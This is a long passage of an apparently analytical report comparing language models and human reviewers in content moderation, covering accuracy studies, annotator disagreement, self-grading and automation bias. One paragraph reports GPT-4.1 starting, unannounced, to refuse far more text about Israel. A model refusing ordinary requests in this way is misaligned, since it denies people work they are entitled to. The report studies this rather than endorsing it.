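| Gemma 4 with written policy | 18 | 9 | 25 | 0.52 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0.22 |

The two methods are effectively tied, since one more wrongly flagged post would lower the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.59. The measured recall is 67%, but the sample contains so few unsafe posts that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

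Even the best system missed a third of the unsafe posts, and nearly half of its flags were wrong. On a network with ten million posts a day, the same rates would produce about 150,000 wrong flags daily.

Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22 because it missed so much. It uses an image classifier from the company Hive, with fixed thresholds for nudity, gore and self-harm, while human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The system wrongly flagged nothing in the random group, which suggests that its thresholds are cautious. Lower thresholds might have caught more but caused some false alarms.

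When the prompt contained only definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Using past decisions achieved the same score but cost more, because each prompt had to include dozens of extra posts and their images. With Gemini 3.5, it cost 2.7 times as much.

This is good evidence against the claim that software needs a steady stream of decisions to apply an existing rule. About 3,000 words of policy worked as well as roughly 100 decisions, some of which Bluesky's software had made. But people wrote the guidelines and the reference labels, though Anthropic's Claude Sonnet drafted some of the detailed rules from Hive's documentation. Without the reference labels, Majumdar and colleagues could not have known that the details helped.

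They also looked at posts that Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, judged differently under the same policy. Two researchers independently chose the better verdict for each post, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.27). When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Somebody would have to decide what the rule means before more labels could help a model with such posts.

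### Where written rules fell short

Policy text did much worse in a test by Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social platform. *Case as Judge* describes 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. Much of the hostility was implied through sarcasm or slanted anecdotes. A language model that received only the policy had a precision of 40–57%, depending on the risk level, and a recall of 41–55%.

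Xiaohongshu's method uses a library of 40,000 labelled cases. Software turns a new post into a structured summary that keeps its most suspicious phrases, then finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. The method had 83–85% precision and 76–90% recall.

The difference from Bluesky may be due to the kind of rule being applied. Language models are trained on countless descriptions of nudity and gore, but they can't determine where one company separates low-risk from medium-risk resentment. The model in the policy-only test was also fairly small, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

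The researchers then added exemptions to the policy that changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. The average precision of a model trained on the old labels fell from 77% to 65%. The library's precision fell only from 85% to 83%, but its labels had been updated. If a fifth of its cases changed, somebody had to relabel about 8,000 of them. With the library, a platform doesn't have to retrain a model each time a rule changes, but it still needs human decisions, and *Case as Judge* acknowledges that the library's accuracy depends on keeping the cases current.

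Past decisions can also give a model information that the full rules leave out, though some models make poor use of it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. The models had to identify the exact rule that a post broke, if any. Adding five similar past cases to the full rules raised Jev's accuracy by between 5 and 22 percentage points in three tests. The largest gain was on Facebook's 41 hate speech rules, where accuracy rose from 29% to 52%. Laya's accuracy rose by 9 points on the Facebook rules and by 1 point in another test, but fell by 1 point in the third.

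A platform may not need many new decisions if it chooses them well. Liu and colleagues, at Meta, ran a model six times on each of 677 training examples and picked out the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Finding such examples takes only the model's answers, so a platform could do it before paying anyone to label them. The hypothetical platform that needed 24 labellers to teach its software 50 changes a week, at 400 examples per change, would need only four labellers if each change took 61 examples.

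That saving may not apply to new code words, because a model that has never seen one may give the same wrong answer six times.

### Labels and feedback from AI

Software can also produce training data. In an experiment by Horych (2025), which Kath and colleagues describe in their survey, three language models voted on whether passages showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on experts' labels, and better than the three language models.

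Voting does not remove a bias that the voters share, whether they are people or models. Kath and colleagues report that some language models consistently flag too little abuse, while others, trained to be cautious, flag too much. Somebody has to compare a sample of the models' labels with human judgements to discover such a bias.

Developers can have a model write the posts too. For a 2022 dataset, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about various groups of people. Classifiers trained on these statements got much better at spotting implied insults, but human evaluators had to validate the labels and correct some of GPT-3's mistakes. Synthetic data also has gaps because some models refuse to write abuse. When researchers prompted models to explain why a post was toxic, the explanations often left out the offensive words that a classifier most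 needs to learn.

Another way to save human effort is to let a model grade answers during training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. People write the principles but don't have to judge each answer.

Liu and colleagues used AI feedback to train a moderation model. They first rewarded the model mainly for reaching the right verdict, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, with little reasoning left. They then had a second model grade each explanation against a rubric, checking, for example, whether it had compared two profile pictures correctly. In one task this raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, but the test was small, so the true gain could be much smaller. Training still required human labels, because part of the reward depended on whether the verdict matched them.

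AI can even draft the policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, gave a model a one-sentence description of a type of forbidden advertisement. The model searched the web, extracted possible rules, removed duplicates and arranged the rest into a policy. A second model then used the policy to judge real advertisements. The table gives the second model's F1 scores with no policy on the subject, with the AI's draft, and with the policy the company's experts wrote.

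| Type of advertisement | No policy | AI draft | Experts' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exploitative content | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Offensive content | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Financial claims | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The draft nearly matched the experts' policy on misrepresentation and exploitation. It fell far short on financial claims, where the right answer depended on the company's own disclaimer requirements, which the model could not find on the web. Someone at the company has to supply that kind of knowledge, but they only need to write it down once.

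### What changes after training

A word's meaning can change while the rules stay the same. In Britain, "gammon" meant only a kind of ham before it became a political insult. Events can also make existing words more hostile, as the pandemic did with some terms for Asian people. Some users change their words on purpose, as communities that discuss eating disorders did.

*HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, reports that studies consistently find sharp drops in accuracy when hate speech classifiers are tested on posts written long before or after their training data. Those studies mostly concern older classifiers. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models, including some recent ones, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 score of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the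 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts.

That looks like a model losing touch with the language, but most of the fall has a duller cause. One of the other models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post in any year. If a model calls every post harmless, its F1 score for harmless posts depends only on the share of posts that really are harmless, *h*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

FLAN-T5-small scored 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the harmless share rose from about 50% to 71%. Hateful posts had become much rarer in the sample, which lowers precision even if a model is as good as before. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's published scores gives the following estimates.

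| GPT-4o | 2017 posts | 2022 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
| Hateful posts caught | 81% | 81% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 31% | 36% |
| F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged slightly more harmless ones. Its training data ran to October 2023, after all of these posts were written, so the test could not measure how it would handle language that appeared after its training.

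In a second experiment in *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words more directly by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. An ordinary synonym might have changed some verdicts too, so the new words may not account for all of these changes. But if they caused even half of them, a platform would give the wrong answer on about one in 20 such posts.

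The model itself may also change. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics and recorded when they refused. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, although OpenAI had announced no such change. Moderation could change in the same way on a platform that rents its model from another company, though the study measured chatbot refusals rather than decisions about users' posts. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) recommends continually checking a model against human judgement and a fixed set of reliable labels.

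### Who notices that a rule needs editing

Supporters of automation reply that if a harmless word becomes an insult, a policy writer can add it to the written policy in a few minutes. Updating a system with examples can be fast too. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts relevant examples into a model's prompt and can start enforcing a rule against a new kind of violation within days.

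*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a July 2026 paper, accepts that editing a prompt is quick but points out that people still have to agree on the wording and test it. Its main objection is that moderation is also a way for a community to govern itself. On a forum run by volunteers, moderators argue over difficult posts, which gradually changes the rules. If a model takes over the individual decisions, the volunteers lose practice and stop seeing the cases that would have made them reconsider. They may also start writing rules that suit the model rather than their members. The paper argues that "AI can only look backward" because language models learn from past language, so a policy prompt can't replace this deliberation.

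Moderation systems don't literally need a constant supply of human decisions. A model can apply a rule that someone wrote this morning to a post from this afternoon, and human moderators also learn from the past. But a model can't look up a community's view on a new question before the community has formed one. The members have to work that out among themselves, and difficult posts often start the discussion.

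This is a good argument for keeping people involved on a forum where the moderators are members and can change the rules. It is weaker for contractors who have no say in Meta's internal guidelines but apply them to strangers' posts. Still, contractors may be the first to see new grey areas, as Narayanan argued, so a company that removes the contractors needs another way to spot them.

Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, so to measure what its software misses, the company has to have people label a random sample. Suppose its software catches 67% of unsafe posts, as Gemini 3.5 did on Bluesky, and the company wants to know if this falls to 57%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical confidence, each round of checks needs about

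$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.67 \times 0.33 + 0.57 \times 0.43)}{(0.67-0.57)^2} \approx 370$$

unsafe posts. If 2.7% of posts are unsafe, people would have to label about 13,500 random posts to find that many. At 500 posts a day, one round would take 27 working days, so a team of 27 could do it in a day. At 300 labels a week, roughly the pace that Liu and colleagues report for Meta's expert reviewers, a round would take most of a year.

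The company could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that its software rates as suspicious and adjusting the totals to compensate, but it would still have to include some posts rated as harmless. The sample would also show only that the software was missing more than before. To fix the policy, the company would need someone who recognised the new insult and knew what it meant.

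## How machine decisions compare with human ones

Software that keeps up with new slang may still make worse decisions than the people it replaces. In August 2023 OpenAI published a comparison of human moderators and GPT-4, then its best model, and described the method in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the rule, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning and reword the rule if it was ambiguous. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

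GPT-4 labelled content about as well as moderators with light training, but experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported that the well-trained group did better in every area tested, though often by a small margin.

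Even in 2023, whether software moderated better than people depended on which people it was compared with. A company whose contractors leave within a year probably has many lightly trained reviewers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies have tested both software and people on harder material.

### Accuracy and cost on video

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser doesn't want to appear beside. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this service. Their 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and about a third were in English. A third of the videos were used to test for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a third for death, injury and war, and a third for children's content, which makers of alcohol or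 medicines may have to avoid.

The reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. The models received the same minute, as video or as still frames, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. They answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
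| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

On this material, people's advantage over the best models was almost entirely in avoiding false alarms, which the F1 scores don't show. Converted into numbers of videos, the results mean that Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 19 of the 823 risky videos and the human reviewers missed about 25. Gemini wrongly flagged about 154 of the 677 harmless videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 13.

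Part of the reason may be that Levi and colleagues flagged a video if a model answered "yes" to any question about a category. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions and each category has five, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless videos. The models also misclassified some videos because of single words. All six classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, two flagged a lawn-care company's "grass dealer" video, and the Gemini models classed adult content about sex toys as children's content.

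The GPT models had the opposite fault on death, injury and war, where GPT-4o missed more than a third of the risky videos. The smaller GPT-4o-mini missed fewer and cost about a seventeenth as much.

Human review cost about 65 cents a video, compared with four cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In total, the human reviewers cost $918 more and made about 135 fewer mistakes, which works out to about $7 for each mistake avoided. That might be worth paying for an alcohol company that could break the law by advertising to children, but perhaps not for a platform that checks millions of videos a day.

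The reference standard favours the reviewers, because it consists of their own labels, corrected where a senior colleague checked a sample and disagreed. In one video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, every model flagged violent content, the reviewer did not, and the senior colleague agreed with the models. Without that check, the models' correct answers would have been counted as errors. But this bias can explain only part of the gap. If the reviewers got about 38 videos wrong and nobody corrected any of them, Gemini's 173 apparent mistakes would still include at least 135 real ones. The bias could be larger only if the senior colleague misread videos in the same way as the reviewers.

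### Tests with no human competitor

Many studies cited as comparisons between machines and humans compare machines with labels that humans made. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten human-labelled datasets into a collection of about 263,000 texts and reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's moderation tool had an average F1 score of 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. SafePhi, a small Microsoft model that the researchers had trained on the collection, scored 0.89. They conclude that moderation needs a "human-first approach", with people overseeing the software.

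Those three scores rank models against one another, so they can't show that a person would have done better. A careful person might also have scored badly, because some of the labels are very odd. One text labelled unsafe reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". Another describes police firing tear gas while a crowd shouts "peace and harmony". Its label follows from a decision to treat every protest tweet in the "force" category as unsafe. Llama Guard classified both texts as safe, and both answers counted as errors.

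SafePhi's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because it was trained on 90% of the collection and tested on the rest. All 48,823 training comments from one source were safe, and 98% of those from another were unsafe, so a model can classify many texts correctly by recognising their source. The other tools had no chance to learn these differences between sources.

In the study, the established tools averaged 0.92 on hateful and harmless statements written by a language model, far above their scores on texts written by people. A company that tests its moderation software on generated posts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

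### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, and a moderator who misses this will punish the people the rule was meant to protect. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation tools on this problem, with Jigsaw's older Perspective tool for comparison. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one each against Black people, gay people and women). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority verdict was the reference standard.

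Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best reached 0.04. A negative kappa means two judges agree less often than they would by chance. For example, if the majority labels 59 of 100 posts as reclaimed and a model labels 50 that way, chance gives 50% agreement. If they agree on only 45%, kappa is −0.10.

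With only 100 posts per slur, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so a slightly negative score is hard to tell from zero. The systems probably did no better than chance on this word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of all the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better than that, and only when their prompts included explicit definitions.

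Adding the definitions to the policy raised the F1 score of four systems and lowered it for two. Google's ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it became more lenient towards everything, including real abuse. The definitions therefore improved some models' scores without necessarily helping them tell the two uses apart.

Some of the failures come from using tools for jobs they were not built for. WildGuard, which scored worst, flagged every reclaimed post, but its makers designed it mainly to check people's requests to chatbots. Llama Guard can only label a text unsafe, which Chance and Chang counted as "derogatory". The general models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and three small ones with seven to nine billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

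The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. Without that information, a model or a contractor on another continent has to infer who is speaking. The audit included no outside reviewers, who might also have struggled. It gives good reason to send such posts to people who know the community, but less reason to rely on human review in general.

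### When five reviewers split three to two

In each of these tests, someone had to decide which answers were correct. Suppose a user comments under a politician's speech, "Somebody should shut him up for good." Three of five reviewers read this as a threat, the other two think the user wants the politician to lose the next election, and the software flags the comment.

| Who counts as correct | Software's score | Average reviewer's score |
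|---|---|---|
| The majority of the five | 100% | 60% |
| Each other reviewer in turn | 60% | 40% |
| A policy writer who would leave the comment up | 0% | 40% |

In the second row, the software agrees with three of the five reviewers. A reviewer who flagged the comment agrees with two of the other four, and a reviewer who did not flag it agrees with one. On average, a reviewer agrees with 40% of the others.

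The same decision can thus count as perfect, mediocre or wrong. In the first two rows, the software beats the average reviewer only because its decision matched the majority's. For the same reason, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, as Richie and colleagues found in simulations.

A platform should use the policy writer's answer if it wants its written rule enforced, since the writer decides what the rule means, but it has more reason to look at reviewers' individual answers if it wants users to accept its decisions. The majority verdict is a convenient substitute for either and works well when nearly all reviewers agree. When five reviewers split three to two, using the majority verdict treats a disputed answer as fact and counts two of them as wrong.

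### Scoring software against individuals

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out how much this matters for published scores. They wanted to know what share of people would agree with a classifier's decision, but first they had to separate real disagreement from slips. Some datasets ask the same person the same question twice. If people give an answer other than their usual one 5% of the time, their two answers will differ on about 9.5% of questions:

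$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

If annotators contradict themselves on 9.5% of repeated questions, researchers can calculate that each answer has a 5% chance of differing from what that annotator would usually say. When a dataset has no repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues estimate this rate from patterns in the whole table of answers. They then estimate each annotator's usual answer and compare the classifier's decision with each of those answers instead of with a single verdict.

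If five annotators agree on how posts should be labeled but each mislabels 5% of them by accident, they will split three to two on only about 2% of posts. If a dataset has far more such splits, most of them reflect real disagreement.

Gordon and colleagues applied their method to a popular set of comments that Jigsaw had collected for detecting toxicity. The usual measure is how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Published models had reached 0.95. But against individual annotators, even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority verdict perfectly would score only 0.73. The same correction barely changed the scores for recognising objects in pictures, where people seldom disagree.

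Annotators tend to disagree most about the posts that matter most to moderators. In a set of 24,000 tweets that Gordon and colleagues discuss, 5% were labeled hate speech by most annotators, but only 1.3% by all of them. About three-quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful therefore had at least one dissenter.

The limit behind the 0.73 also applies to human moderators, because a person who has to keep or remove a comment will disappoint everyone who would have chosen differently. Moderators of one popular Reddit community disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts, according to research that Gordon and colleagues cite. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with the decisions of Reddit's own moderators and found an accuracy of 64% in the median community. That is poor, but because moderators disagree with each other, a second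 human would not have scored 100% either.

The correction is also less relevant where a company has a detailed rule. Jigsaw's annotators gave their own view of whether a comment was toxic, while Meta's reviewers have to apply Meta's definition even if their own differs. If the reviewers disagree about a post, some may have misread the rule.

Basile, Fell and colleagues, in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, object more broadly to scoring models against a single "ground truth", because several answers may be correct. Practice has changed only partly since 2021. Chance and Chang used a collection of slurs that includes every annotator's answer without marking any as correct, but they still took a majority vote to calculate kappa. One of the ten datasets in Machlovi and colleagues' collection draws on 7,912 annotators to place each comment on a continuous scale of hatefulness.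 Machlovi and colleagues reduced this to two labels by calling everything above 0.5 unsafe.

### How Meta measures its own accuracy

Companies face the same problem when they grade their own decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates how often its removals and other actions were right. People label a sample of the posts Meta acted on as violating or not. Because labellers make mistakes, Meta may have two people review a sample and a third break ties.

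The second opinion is well worth having. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 5% of posts and they make their mistakes independently. The final label is then wrong only if at least two of the three would have been wrong:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

The error rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, and Meta needs the third person for fewer than one post in ten. Voting doesn't correct a misreading that all three share.

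*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave Meta's first worldwide figures for precision, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also put the mistakes at less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even a rate this low could mean a large number of mistakes (0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million).

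Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026. On Instagram, the share of wrongful removals seems to have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% while Meta was introducing its newer AI systems, which is an improvement if the graders' standards stayed the same. These figures combine machine and human decisions, so they don't show how the two compare. Like any measure of precision, they also leave out the violating posts that Meta missed.

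Meta measures missed posts separately, through prevalence, which is the share of all views that were of violating content. Violating posts with more views therefore count for more. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which people label a sample of views, with more of the sample drawn from places where violations are more likely.

Violations are so rare that small labelling errors can greatly distort their measured prevalence. If eight views in 10,000 show forbidden nudity and labellers wrongly mark another three, Meta will report 11. Something similar happened at the end of 2025, when the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to reviewers labelling differently after better training and changes in how they work.

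### When software also does the grading

In the same announcement, in March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next enforcement report, Meta credited large language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The models may well have done so, but the fall is smaller than the rise caused by retraining Instagram's reviewers. If AI labelled some of the new samples, as Meta had planned, part of the improvement could come from the change of labeller.

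Software that grades a moderation model may make the same mistakes as the model and so overstate its precision. Suppose a model removes 1,000 posts, and 100 of them are harmless jokes that it misclassified. Graders who understand the jokes will measure its precision at 90%. If the same model grades its own removals, the measured precision will be 100%. If a different model grades them and misclassifies half of the same jokes, the measured precision will be 95%.

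Estimates of prevalence are even less accurate when the same model removes posts and measures what is left. On Bluesky, Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of every 27 unsafe posts. If it had removed those and then checked the remaining posts, it would have found no unsafe ones, because it had already judged the other nine to be safe. The platform would have reported that it had no unsafe posts when about nine in every 1,000 were still up.

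Software can still do most of the labelling if people check enough of it. Suppose a grading model is wrong about 5% of removed posts. By relabelling a random 1,000 of those posts, people can estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points and correct the published precision to match. At 500 posts a day, one person could do this in two days. Estimating prevalence takes far larger samples because violations are rare. With these checks, Meta could keep its promise that people will measure performance, even if software produced nearly all the labels.

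The human standard would then rest on very few people, so it would matter more who they are. Fifteen thousand reviewers are bound to include some who recognise a reclaimed slur or a joke in dialect, but a team of ten might not. The model would then learn the team's mistake, apply it and use it to grade decisions, without anyone objecting. The remaining graders would need to come from many communities, or at least know when to ask someone from a community they don't know well.

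### Which gaps have closed

Models are now clearly cheaper than human reviewers. In the video study, the cheapest models cost less than one-thirtieth as much, though the larger GPT-4o saved far less. The best models had also caught up with human reviewers in finding risky videos, and did slightly better on drug-related content and children's content.

Meta says its newer systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and cut mistakes by over 60%. It also says large language models outperformed its human reviewers at detecting fake celebrity accounts. In November 2026 Harrison Dupré gave a lower average of 13% fewer mistakes than people. Meta does not explain who decided which answers were right in the solicitation test, or how many cases it contained, so the exact sizes of these gains deserve some caution. The celebrity result is easy to believe, since a reviewer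 may never have heard of a singer who is famous in another country, and software can check many profile details at once.

In tests by OpenAI in 2023 and Pinterest in 2026, language models performed about as well as ordinary reviewers but worse than trained specialists. The two tests used different material, so the similar results do not mean that models failed to improve in between. They suggest that matching an ordinary reviewer is easier than matching a specialist.

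The high rate of false alarms on video may already have fallen, because the models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Better models should make fewer mistakes like the one about the lawn-care company, where the evidence was in the video. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the right decision can depend on who is speaking and to whom. A stronger model can make better use of the author's biography and earlier posts if the platform supplies them, but neither a model nor a human stranger can reliably infer that information from the post alone.

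## Does adding a human reviewer improve decisions?

Supporters and critics of automation mostly agree that people should still review difficult cases. Roberts, Willner and Meta all expected some human review to remain. Kath and colleagues, writing about software that labels training data, call a human in the loop "indispensable" for catching its failures. But a reviewer can change a correct decision to a wrong one, or approve whatever the software suggests.

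### When escalation reduces errors

Suppose a machine makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 93% right, so it makes 70,000 mistakes. It gets only 60% right on the 100,000 cases with its lowest confidence scores, so 40,000 of the mistakes are there. If people decide those cases instead and get 80% right, they make 20,000 mistakes, and the total falls to 50,000.

Now suppose the machine is still right 93% of the time overall, but is right on 85% of the cases it is least sure of. It would make 15,000 mistakes on those cases, while people would still make 20,000, so sending those cases to people would add 5,000 mistakes.

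If people get a share *h* of *n* escalated cases right and the machine would have got a share *m* right, escalation changes the number of errors by

$$n(m - h)$$

so it helps only if *h* is greater than *m*. Accuracy on all the other cases makes no difference. People who are worse than the machine on average can still improve its decisions if they do better where it struggles. People who are better on average can make things worse if the escalated cases are the ones that they find hardest too.

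Escalation also leaves the machine's confident mistakes in place. In the first example, 30,000 errors remain among the 900,000 cases that nobody reviewed.

Reviews also cost money. In the first example, people review 100,000 cases to avoid 20,000 mistakes, or five reviews per mistake avoided. This is worth paying for only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than the price of five reviews, which is probably true for a missed threat but may not be for a deleted joke.

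### Experiments with people and AI together

These calculations assume that people judge a case equally well whether or not they can see the machine's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If the scores follow a bell curve, the second result puts the typical combined score at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores.

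Combining people and AI produced better decisions than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the AI's decisions worse when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both outcomes on different tasks, using the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
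| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling the AI. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, a contractor who is less accurate than the software is also poorly equipped to supervise it.

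This evidence against escalation is weaker than it first appears. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance. Letting people make the final decision on hotel reviews lowered accuracy by four percentage points, but they might still have helped with the few reviews that were hardest for the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that it may be worth including people who lower average performance if they prevent rare but disastrous errors.

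Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though the experiments also differed in other ways. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

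Adding a person to a strong model can improve its performance. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o solved more problems than GPT-4o did alone. The paper attributes such gains to people's skill at getting useful answers from the model, checking them for errors and trusting them only as much as they deserve. A contract moderator with under a minute per post has little chance to do any of this.

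### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's suggestion too readily and discount evidence against it, a tendency that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment that tested how well 2,784 people could catch errors attributed to an AI. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure taken from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some of them, but presented them all as extracted by an AI.

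Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the rules about which emissions counted, they caught only 31% of the errors. They also rejected correct answers. Only 21% accepted one figure that was right for a technical reason few of them knew.

A moderator would have little trouble seeing that software had mistaken a lawn-care video for drug dealing, but would find it harder to notice that the software had misapplied an exemption for news reporting. A review queue is likely to contain many errors of the second kind.

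Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The extra work made them reject fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

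Nobody in the experiment did the task without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether a participant missed the harder errors because they trusted the AI or because they didn't understand the rules and would have got the answer wrong anyway. Each person's score also came from only seven tables, so the rates for particular kinds of error rest on very few examples.

Human review can lose much of its benefit even if reviewers defer to the machine only some of the time. Suppose reviewers get 80% of escalated cases right on their own, and the machine gets 60% right. If reviewers accept the machine's answer without thinking in half of the cases, their accuracy falls to 70%, and escalating 100,000 cases avoids 10,000 mistakes instead of 20,000. If they always accept the machine's answer, escalation avoids no mistakes, and the platform still has to pay for 100,000 reviews.

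Some people are more prone to automation bias than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found a much weaker effect. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts doing familiar work.

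Moderation contractors resemble both groups in some ways. They are trained and do the job every day, but they have quotas, and *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. Specialists with more time should be better at resisting a bad suggestion.

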